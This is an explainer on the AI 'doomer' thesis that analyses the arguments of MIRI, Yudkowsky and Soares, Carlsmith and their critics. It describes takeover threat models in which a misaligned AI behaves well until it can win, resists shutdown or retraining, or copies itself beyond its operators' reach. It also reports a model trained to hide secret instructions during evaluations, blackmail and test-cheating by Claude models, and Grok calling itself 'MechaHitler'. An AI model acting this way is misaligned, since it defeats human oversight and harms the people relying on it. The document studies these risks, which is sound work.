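# The AI "doomer" thesis: what it is said to claim and what its proponents hold

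## Two claims about dangerous AI and how they differ

The AI "doomer" thesis is the view that advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Its proponents include AI researchers, philosophers and some heads of AI companies. They disagree widely about how likely the catastrophe is and how it would happen.

Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The usual worry is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Misalignment does not require hostility. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the danger was indifference, because an AI might use the scarce resources people need to survive for something else.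 It dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction. Misalignment could lead to extinction or to disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, which might happen even if everyone survived.

Outsiders often take the thesis to be that advanced AI will be dangerous because it is so capable (the capability claim). Most proponents instead hold that advanced AI could become dangerous, and that people may then be unable to halt or correct it before the harm is permanent (the failure-to-stop claim). The failure-to-stop claim is weaker in that it treats danger as possible rather than certain, but stronger in that it includes a prediction about people and institutions.

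### Why neither claim implies the other

Either claim can be true without the other. If every advanced AI system turned out to be dangerous, but engineers caught each one early and switched it off or repaired it, the capability claim would be true and the failure-to-stop claim false. The reverse would hold if advanced AI were nearly always harmless, but nobody could intervene in time in the rare bad case.

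Aircraft and nuclear power show that the first kind of world is ordinary. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators grounded the fleet, Boeing changed the flight-control software, and the aircraft returned to service. After an explosion destroyed one of the four reactors at Chernobyl in 1986, Soviet engineers modified the surviving reactors of the same design, and the plant's last working reactor ran until 2000. The deaths could not be undone, and land around Chernobyl remains closed, but in both cases people were still able to investigate and change the design. In the failure-to-stop claim, "permanent" harm means harm after which no one can do that.

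Evidence that AI is hazardous is different in kind from evidence that people will fail to contain it. A test showing that a model can design a pathogen bears on the hazard. Whether its operators would notice an attempt and could interrupt it depends on monitoring, access and the operators themselves. The distinction is therefore more than verbal, even though some speakers who call AI dangerous probably already mean that containment will fail, because they think a reliably contained hazard is not really dangerous.

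### The risk as a product of two factors

The distinction fits in one line:

P(catastrophe) = P(danger arises) × P(not stopped, given that it arises)

"Danger arises" here means that some AI system starts behaving in a way that would end in catastrophe if nobody stopped or corrected it. The second factor is a conditional probability, so it covers only the cases in which the danger has already arisen.

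In a hypothetical example, Anna thinks AI is 90% likely to become dangerous, but that if it does, there is only a 1% chance that people fail to stop it. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Ben thinks AI is only 20% likely to become dangerous, but that if it does, there is a 50% chance that people fail to stop it. His estimate is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, about eleven times Anna's, even though she is far more convinced that AI will be dangerous.

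If Ben shared Anna's confidence in human control, his figure would drop from 10% to 0.2%, even if his view of AI itself stayed the same. If Anna shared Ben's pessimism about control, hers would rise from 0.9% to 45%. The gap between their figures therefore comes mainly from their disagreement about control, not about whether AI will be dangerous.

Danger may arise more than once, so the second factor in the formula has to cover all the episodes together. Suppose people have a 1% chance of failing to contain each dangerous episode, and the episodes are independent. Over 100 episodes, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The overall risk can therefore be high even when people almost always contain the danger, if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Engineers can learn from plane crashes because a single crash does not cause a catastrophe on that scale.

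People confuse the two claims partly because greater capability can raise both factors. A more capable system can do more damage if its aims are wrong, and its owners will trust it with more important work. It may also act faster than its overseers, get around their restrictions, and be so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. Someone who mainly fears a failure to stop such a system will therefore talk a lot about capability, and listeners will think they are hearing the capability claim. But greater capability does not necessarily increase the risk. A more capable system might also understand its users' intentions better or help engineers oversee other systems, and either would lower the risk.

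Proponents are also partly to blame for the confusion. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents extinction as certain, not just possible, if anyone builds the AI. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead divided the risk into six steps and gave a probability for each.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Concern about whether intelligent machines could be stopped is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing asked where people would stand if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. He expected people to feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*,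 he supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking with each other. He concluded that people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control", as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*.

In these remarks, Turing foresaw a loss of control but did not clearly regard it as a catastrophe. He mentioned the off switch in an "even if" clause, so he was not predicting whether it would work, and the injury he named was to human pride. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads the talks as satire with a serious purpose, aimed mainly at intellectuals who wanted to protect their own standing. On this reading, Turing truly believed that such machines were possible and hoped they would spread power more widely.

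The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came much closer to the failure-to-stop claim. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He offered modest evidence, which was that checkers programs could learn to beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He argued that because machines act faster than people, people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. If we use a machine with which we "cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", he wrote, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want.

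Wiener's version of the failure-to-stop claim requires only a machine that acts faster than its overseer, so it is good evidence that the claim can stand without a forecast of superintelligence. He held that machines could outdo people at particular tasks without exceeding human intelligence, and he expected the brain to keep some advantage for a long time. He also gave an early description of misalignment. Engineers could train a machine for nuclear war only on war games, he argued, because gaining real experience would probably mean destroying humanity. If the games' scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

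The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, forecast superintelligence in a 1965 paper. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

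The documentary filmmaker James Barrat traced Good's later thinking through his friends and papers. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat observes that writers who quote the passage usually leave out the proviso about docility. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, where Good said that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 1965, Good expected as much from machine capability as anyone has since and wanted it soon, but he saw a danger that the machine would not be docile.

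### Four ways of being unable to stop

"Unable to stop" covers at least four different situations.

A failure to notice occurs when people do not recognise the danger until it is too late to act. Wiener imagined a bottle factory with a program to maximise production. The owner could have switched it off at any time, but he goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared him to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but send back no sense of where the limbs are, so that the patient cannot stay upright. With a machine that outpaces us, Wiener warned, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

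A failure to shut down comes later, when people have decided to stop a running system and cannot. Wiener's example was the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the counter-spell, he might have drowned before finding it. A modern equivalent would be an AI system that has copied itself onto computers its operators do not control, so that cutting the power to the original machine would achieve little.

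The off switch can also work while people are too dependent on the system to use it. A country might run its ports, payments and electricity grid through an AI system that its officials have come to distrust, but leave it on because turning it off would stop food deliveries within days. This kind of dependence can grow out of many sensible decisions, without any resistance from the machine. Butler had something like this in mind in 1863, when he wrote that "day by day we are becoming more subservient" to machines, a line that the campaign group PauseAI quotes among its warnings. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener agreed that computers might gain the upper hand and attributed the danger to "intellectual laziness" about what people can leave to them.

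Finally there is a failure to hold back, in which companies or states cannot agree to stop building more dangerous systems. Two firms may both prefer a slower pace, yet each keeps going because it expects the other to. Good came to fear this kind of failure. In a short autobiography from 1998, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence of 1965 should be "extinction". His reason was that international competition left people unable to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called humanity lemmings. He did not revise his forecast of what the machines would be able to do.

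### Stopping a system and stopping its development

The failures to notice, to shut down and to give up involve a system that is already running. Its operator has to act, perhaps within minutes, using technical or organisational means such as monitoring, access controls and a backup for whatever the system was doing. The failure to hold back involves systems that do not exist yet. Stopping their development would take years of agreement among many companies and governments, and a way to check that everyone complies.

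Shutting down a dangerous system and halting AI development are separate problems. An operator who shuts down a system does not prevent a rival from training a similar one next month, and an agreement to halt development would leave existing systems in service, including any with faults. The remark that people can "always pull the plug" may therefore be a fair answer to concerns about one running system, but it does not address an industry that keeps building new ones.

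The two-factor formula fits AI development less neatly than it fits a running system. An agreement never to build a certain kind of AI lowers the first factor, because it keeps the danger from arising, while an agreement to halt after a serious warning sign lowers the second. Failure to hold back can therefore raise both factors.

Wiener saw the difference in scale. He warned about machines too fast for their operators, then turned to the development of science, which is so slow that a single scientist sees only a small part of it. In both cases, the human lacks timely information. He rejected as naive the assumption that the faster "we rush ahead to employ the new powers", the better the result.

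### P(doom) and the word "doomer"

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, apparently in a 2009 comment. It spread in 2023 after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Published estimates range from 0% (the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% or more (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Yudkowsky's is above 95%.

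These numbers are often estimates of different things. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, also gave 50%, assuming someone builds superintelligence. Even a clearly defined p(doom) doesn't show the two probabilities that are multiplied to get it. Ben's 10% could also come from someone who is certain that AI will become dangerous and gives people a 90% chance of stopping it.

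In the 2000s, the word "doomer" was in use on internet forums about peak oil, among people who expected society to collapse once oil production declined. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon of a despairing man in his twenties who had given up. Commentary on climate change made the word more widely known from 2019, and people later applied it to those worried about AI.

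The older sense fits them poorly, because it implies that nothing can be done. The Singularity Institute had already rejected that attitude, reasoning that trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined. The label is also ambiguous about likelihood. According to *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an online explainer, critics apply it both to people who find AI-caused extinction plausible enough to justify precautions and to people who find it highly probable. Many AI researchers and heads of AI laboratories hold the milder view. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI hold the stronger one, but even they generally think prevention is worth attempting.

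Some of the objections come from people close to the debate. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word turns a belief, which evidence could change, into an identity that people defend. Outsiders use the word more than the people it describes, and it has no agreed meaning. The essay's author had assumed it meant a p(doom) above about 80%, but heard several other definitions after asking around at a party. The essay proposes "AI pessimist" for someone who expects a bad outcome and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks one possible enough to worry about. Neither term has replaced "doomer", which some people who dislike it still use because they have no better short word.

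Critics divide the field in their own ways. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom". An earlier division set people concerned with present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, against people concerned with future AI that escapes control. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) tries to break down that opposition. It objects that "misalignment" can serve as a euphemism for harms, and warns that talk of existential risk helps technology companies attract investment by making AI sound extremely powerful. That warning applies most directly to the capability claim, because a company gains less from telling investors that it may be unable to switch its product off. The paper also identifies what is arguably the main disagreement between the two camps, which is how likely AI is to get out of control.

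## The argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The best-known case that people would lose control of advanced AI is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and his colleague Nate Soares published in September 2025. They argue largely through parables, and one of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI named Sable. MIRI's essay *The Problem* makes the case without the stories. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, with major contributions from Mitchell Howe, and Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed it. MIRI published it on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. It makes five points, four about the danger and one about how to avoid it.

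### From human-level AI to extinction

MIRI begins by arguing that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days, without studying any human games. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can also add computing power more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain, which had to fit through the birth canal. An AI could then help improve itself, a feedback loop that Good called an intelligence explosion.

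The essay exaggerates how quickly machines pull ahead when it claims that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter otherwise sympathetic to the essay called this hyperbolic and estimated that chess programs took about 40 years to go from comparable with people to far better. Go programs took about eight years. AI may still not be limited to the human level, but slower progress would give people more time to study AI systems roughly as capable as they are.

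MIRI next argues that a superintelligence would very probably behave as if it had a goal, meaning only that it would keep changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it had desires or feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, always plays to win, and when an opponent blocks its plan it finds another. MIRI argues that any long and complicated job needs this kind of persistence, because events keep disrupting plans, and that companies will build persistent systems because they want AI that can do such jobs. Such a system would treat a person who got in its way like any other obstacle.

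Persistence would be welcome if an AI's goals were good, but MIRI thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, because engineers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece. MIRI describes such systems as "grown". Engineers write a learning algorithm that gradually adjusts a vast number of values inside a neural network until the network's outputs score well. Nobody decides what each value should do, and nobody can yet read a system's goals from the finished network.

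Researchers call the problem of choosing a safe goal "outer alignment" and the problem of getting a chosen goal into the system "inner alignment". MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem and explains it mainly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes, and it left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI might likewise learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour once the AI has new options.

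Good behaviour in tests would not show what goals a model has, because training on human ratings rewards whatever behaviour the raters like, regardless of what produces it. MIRI cites a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions, which it kept secret during evaluations. Because the researchers had planted the instructions, the experiment is evidence that a model can hide a goal, but not that ordinary training would give it one to hide.

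MIRI's fourth point is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Besides using up the resources people need to live, it might treat people as rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. It might also build so much machinery that the waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable within months. Some optimists reply that even a superior agent gains by trading with a weaker one, as the economist David Ricardo showed. MIRI answers that once people had cars, they stopped trading with horses and turned the surplus ones into glue.

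As a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to work like designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations so that they need few expensive tests.

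Finally, the book argues that governments can still prevent this. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. Its first step would be an "off switch", meaning the hardware tracking, monitored sites and chain of command that governments would need to shut AI projects down.

### Where the inability to stop comes in

The authors hold that a superintelligence made with present methods would almost certainly be dangerous. This is narrower than the capability claim, because they do not think that capability is dangerous by itself. MIRI accepts that relentless pursuit of a goal is good if the goal is good, and it expects that safe ways to build a superintelligence exist in principle. To conclude that extinction would follow, the authors also need the failure-to-stop claim, and the essay includes all four kinds of failure.

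People might fail to notice the danger because a misaligned superintelligence would behave well until it was strong enough to win. MIRI calls this an obvious strategy that even fairly unintelligent humans can manage. It adds that if developers reject systems whose thought patterns look dangerous, they may end up with systems that hide such thoughts.

A goal-oriented system would tend to resist both shutdown and retraining, even without anything like a survival instinct. Such a system is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. Its makers could bury it underground with no network connection, but it would then be useless to them, because they are building AI to affect the world.

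MIRI discusses the other two failures, the failure to give up and the failure to hold back, more briefly. It expects shutting down the leading AI systems to become more costly as the world economy becomes more entangled with AI. It also expects that if a cautious company halted its work, less cautious ones would carry on.

Yudkowsky and Soares put both factors in the two-factor formula close to 1 for a superintelligence built with present methods. A critic who wants to lower their estimate substantially has to show that one of the factors is much lower than they think.

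### Why there would be only one try

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching how it fails and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would not work for a superintelligence. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they divide AI development into two periods. In "Before", AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. In "After", it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Researchers can test their methods safely only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

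Trial and error would then fail for two reasons: a fatal mistake would leave nobody to learn from it, and the earlier tests would be poor evidence. An AI with no realistic chance of taking over has little reason to try, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do with a real chance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing a future dictator by making him mock dictator of a town whose people are watching him and can still beat him up.

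Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it had a chance to take over. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about. They could instead try to read its internal states and predict what it would do. They would then need a theory of how those states change as an AI becomes superintelligent, and they could not test that theory in advance either.

Yudkowsky restates the argument at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA probe whose battery began to fail after six years on Mars. The engineers had expected that something would need fixing, so they had built the probe to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so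 the probe could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that a way of correcting mistakes is little help when the mistake disables it. A superintelligence that resisted retraining would pose a similar problem.

Many critics reply that AI will become powerful gradually, which would give people time to learn. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published through the AI company Mechanize, points out that there is a wide range between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle. Nobody could simply switch it off, but it could not wipe out humanity. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI systems to pass through this range too, and people to find and fix problems along the way. They note that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5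 because the company released them, observed the problems and patched them.

An alignment researcher made a similar case in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post. The researcher argued that if models tended to deceive people and pursue their own goals, this would show up in small failures long before a fatal one. For no such failures to appear, the models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher granted that people might explain the failures away, but said they would then have had "many shots and missed them all".

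Yudkowsky answers that gradual change does not guarantee enough time. The German army crossed into France in 1940 one battalion after another, and the French still could not rebuild their defences before they lost. Defenders of the book add that however many failures researchers fix along the way, there will be only one first time that their methods are used on an AI capable of taking over. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would give no warning, and that any clear disaster beforehand would almost certainly involve a much weaker AI. One commenter who found their argument persuasive allowed that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected stronger AIs to come along later.

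If the first serious failure is fatal, there is almost by definition only one try. That does not mean earlier experience is useless, and Yudkowsky denies ever having said that people should rely on theory alone. Paul Christiano, quoted by a commenter under *Irretrievability*, complained that Yudkowsky often slides from "you have to get it right first time" to "you can't learn anything beforehand". Christiano expects experiments to teach researchers a lot.

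The main disagreement is about how well lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones. One sceptic in the LessWrong discussion compared this to a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too. Another critic, commenting on MIRI's essay, thought there might be several years in which AI was about as good as people at most work. During that time, the critic argued, researchers could study those systems and perhaps use them for alignment research or to guard against stronger ones. This critic still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

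Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that space probes sometimes work the first time, so having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. They expect failure because they think AI researchers understand their systems far less well than NASA's engineers understood theirs. If that understanding improved enough, the single try would be much more likely to succeed.

### The condition and the title

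The book's thesis is conditional. As quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, it concerns a superintelligence that someone builds "using anything remotely like current techniques". In its essay, MIRI similarly expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. The authors are nearly certain of extinction in that case, but they do not claim that such a superintelligence has to be built.

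A hypothetical example shows how much the condition matters. Suppose there is a 95% chance that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence with present methods, and a 40% chance that someone does. The risk from this source is 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%. If an international agreement cut the chance of anyone building it to 2%, the risk would fall to 1.9%, even though the 95% estimate would be unchanged.

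MIRI's best-known estimate has a different condition, the lack of an aggressive policy response in the near term. In that case, its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%". Superintelligence might not be built even without such a response, so the estimate is partly a forecast of what companies and governments will do. It doesn't include how likely the leaders think the response is. If Yudkowsky means his own p(doom) of over 95% unconditionally, it implies that he also expects governments not to act in time.

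The title keeps the word "if" but leaves out the condition that superintelligence is built with present methods. Read on its own, it seems to mean that any superintelligence would kill everyone, however carefully people made it and however long they waited, which is close to the capability claim. Some reviewers dropped the "if" as well. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone. If they believed that, they would have no reason to call for a ban. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* called the book's conclusion "dire and absolute" and reported that the book did not offer slower development as an option. MIRI's essay, however, envisages a long delay in which several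 generations of researchers might work on alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares share the blame for this. The essay contains the sentence "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies", with no mention of methods. The detailed story of Sable is also easy to take for a forecast, and they had to explain in the *Resources for Part II* of their supplement that it "isn't a prediction".

### Can anyone test the theory?

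In December 2025 a reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the book's thesis unproven and wrote that it depended on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI. Barnett and colleagues go further and argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because companies trained it to sound friendly.

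Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would make anyone a suspect. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make language models friendly, and later said their theory had always been compatible with this.

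Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in their supplement, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour that they think point to "alien drives" in current models. Examples include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is recognisably human and rare. They are right that the list does not show alien motives, but it does show that companies sometimes get behaviour they did not intend. A superintelligence with ordinary human vices could still be dangerous.

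Barnett and colleagues' criticism of the evolution analogy is stronger. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which doesn't record what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so it should shape behaviour much more closely. They think training is more like upbringing. A child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree. If they are right, people mostly get what they train for, and MIRI's argument that training produces the wrong goals loses its main support.

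Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of being unscientific by arguing that people sometimes cannot run tests under the conditions that matter. They imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have many successful predictions behind them and would want to launch at once. Their only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The delivery would fail because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light.

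This is a fair defence of the final step in the argument, since nobody can safely test what a superintelligence would do with a real chance to take over. The same problem affects Barnett and colleagues' forecast that gradual correction will keep working up to superintelligence. But the defence does not cover the earlier steps, because researchers can test on present systems whether training instils the intended goals and whether those goals survive in new situations.

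When the alignment researcher on LessWrong asked what evidence from current models would change the pessimists' minds, one of them answered that models would have to show close to zero failures on safety tests, or researchers would have to understand completely how GPT-2 Small, a small and old language model, works. They added that even this would probably not change their overall view. This lends some support to the complaint that the theory is hard to dislodge, though the answer came from one person who is not an author of the book.

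The unfalsifiability objection is mainly about whether danger will arise, so it concerns the capability claim, while the argument from Microsoft and gradual correction concerns the failure-to-stop claim. Barnett and colleagues could be wrong about one and right about the other.

### Would people keep control anyway?

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in the newsletter Understanding AI, accepts much more of the book. The reviewer expects AI to surpass human intelligence, perhaps fairly soon, and agrees that engineers cannot make a trained system reliably follow human values, but doubts that such a system would gain enough power to kill everyone. The objection is therefore to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people would be unable to stop it.

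Yudkowsky and Soares hold that some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, however clever. Yet they also guess that a superintelligence might need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. The reviewer replies that, by their own argument, if living things are as unpredictable as neural networks, even a superintelligence would have to run slow experiments, and people would have time to react. The reviewer also objects that intelligence is not the same as power, a point central to the 2026 exchange between Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander.

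Its most practical suggestion is that people could get help from other AI systems. Someone losing to a chess program can run a copy of it and follow the copy's advice, which gives about an even chance of winning. The reviewer expects rival companies to be only months apart and people to still be able to copy leading models and give them different goals. A rogue AI would then face humans "advised by the second-best AI".

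Yudkowsky and Soares reject such plans because nobody knows how to make any of the AIs care about people, and because the plan would get only one try. In *Irretrievability* Yudkowsky adds that several superintelligences could make a deal that left humanity out. This is a problem for the reviewer, who has already accepted that engineers cannot align AI reliably, because the defenders would be built with the same unreliable methods. But Yudkowsky's reply also depends on the AIs finding each other, trusting each other and reaching an agreement before any of them exposes the others. The reply is much weaker against AI helpers that are only slightly more capable than people, because people could still check their work.

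Reason's reviewer argues that people often manage things they do not understand. Farmers grew food for thousands of years without knowing any biochemistry. Markets direct resources worldwide and have made people richer, although nobody designed or fully understands them. The reviewer accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating incomplete understanding as a lack of control.

Farming is a good example of control without understanding, so it counts against the claim that people would fail to stop a dangerous AI. But farmers learned by trial and error, which was possible because people survived the bad harvests and could plant again, and crops do not change their behaviour to mislead farmers. The reviewer says that no individual fully controls a market, so the success of markets suggests that something can do good even when it is out of anyone's control. That is a reason to doubt that danger will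 arise, but it gives no reason to think that people could stop it if it did.

The Reason review also criticizes the book's definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer argues that including steering makes every intelligent system dangerous by definition. In the reviewer's account, language models only predict, and the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are ordinary software that engineers can read. This objection targets the capability claim, but its factual premise is wrong, because companies train the models themselves to plan and to carry out long tasks. MIRI had already pointed to OpenAI's o1 as a model that planned further ahead than its predecessors and was more tenacious. The definition does blur two abilities, but MIRI's case for goal-oriented behaviour doesn't depend on it, because that case rests on what long tasks require.

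## Joseph Carlsmith's argument in six numbered steps

Joseph Carlsmith was much less certain of catastrophe than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still found the risk disturbing. His report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and put a probability on each. One step covers whether people could correct a dangerous system, which makes the failure-to-stop claim unusually explicit.

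The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith did not assume that AI would improve suddenly or that one system would dominate the rest.

Power-seeking means acquiring things like money, computing power and influence, which help with almost any goal. A system with a flawed goal would therefore have a reason to acquire them and to resist losing them. Carlsmith contrasted this with the passive damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to avoid the clean-up. The recoveries from Chernobyl and the 737 MAX crashes are limited precedents for AI, because those machines did not resist the engineers who corrected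 their designs.

### The six steps and their product

Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities up to that point.

| Step | What happens by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
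| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of the futures civilisation could still reach | 95% | 5.1% |

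Carlsmith doubted the second step because collections of specialised programs, none of which plans strategically, might do most of the work instead. He found the third step harder to judge. He expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but he thought engineers might only need to stop a system from seeking power in the situations it would actually face, which might not be so hard.

To show why anyone would use an AI system that might turn on them, Carlsmith imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. The chimpanzees would design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of either. In a pandemic, people would face strong pressure to use them, and those who refused would fall behind rivals who used them.

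### Where people fail to stop it

The failure to stop AI systems comes mainly in the fifth step, after they have already done enormous damage. The question is then whether people can contain them, which Carlsmith called "correction". Correction might be easy, as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It would be much harder if the system had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

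In the two-factor formula, the first four steps give a 13.5% chance that danger arises, and the fifth gives a 40% chance that people do not stop it. All four kinds of failure appear in Carlsmith's report. For example, people might be able to remove every copy of a system only by destroying all computers, and be unwilling to do that.

The match with the formula is only approximate. People already fail to hold back in the earlier steps, when they release systems they have reason to distrust. The fifth step could also prove false without anyone intervening, because a system might lack something it needs to take over, such as laboratories or a chip factory costing billions of dollars. The 40% therefore depends on the AI's limits as well as the competence of the people opposing it.

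Suppose a reader accepts all of Carlsmith's other numbers but gives the fifth step only a 5% chance:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.6%

The risk falls to an eighth of Carlsmith's estimate, even though the reader agrees with him about how likely AI is to become dangerous. If the reader thought people were certain to fail, the risk would be 12.8%.

Lowering the probability of the third step to 5% would also give 0.6%, because Carlsmith gave the third and fifth steps the same probability, 40%. The calculation shows that evidence about alignment alone cannot determine the size of the risk, but it does not show that correction is more important than alignment.

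### Carlsmith's later estimates

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%, but he did not say there which steps had changed. Only the third and fifth steps had probabilities low enough that raising one alone could have doubled the total. The first two steps have also become more plausible since 2021, because companies are now seriously building AI agents. Treating both as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives a total of 9.9%.

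Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. The 5% estimate covered only power-seeking AI and had a 2070 deadline, so the newer figure is not a direct revision of it.

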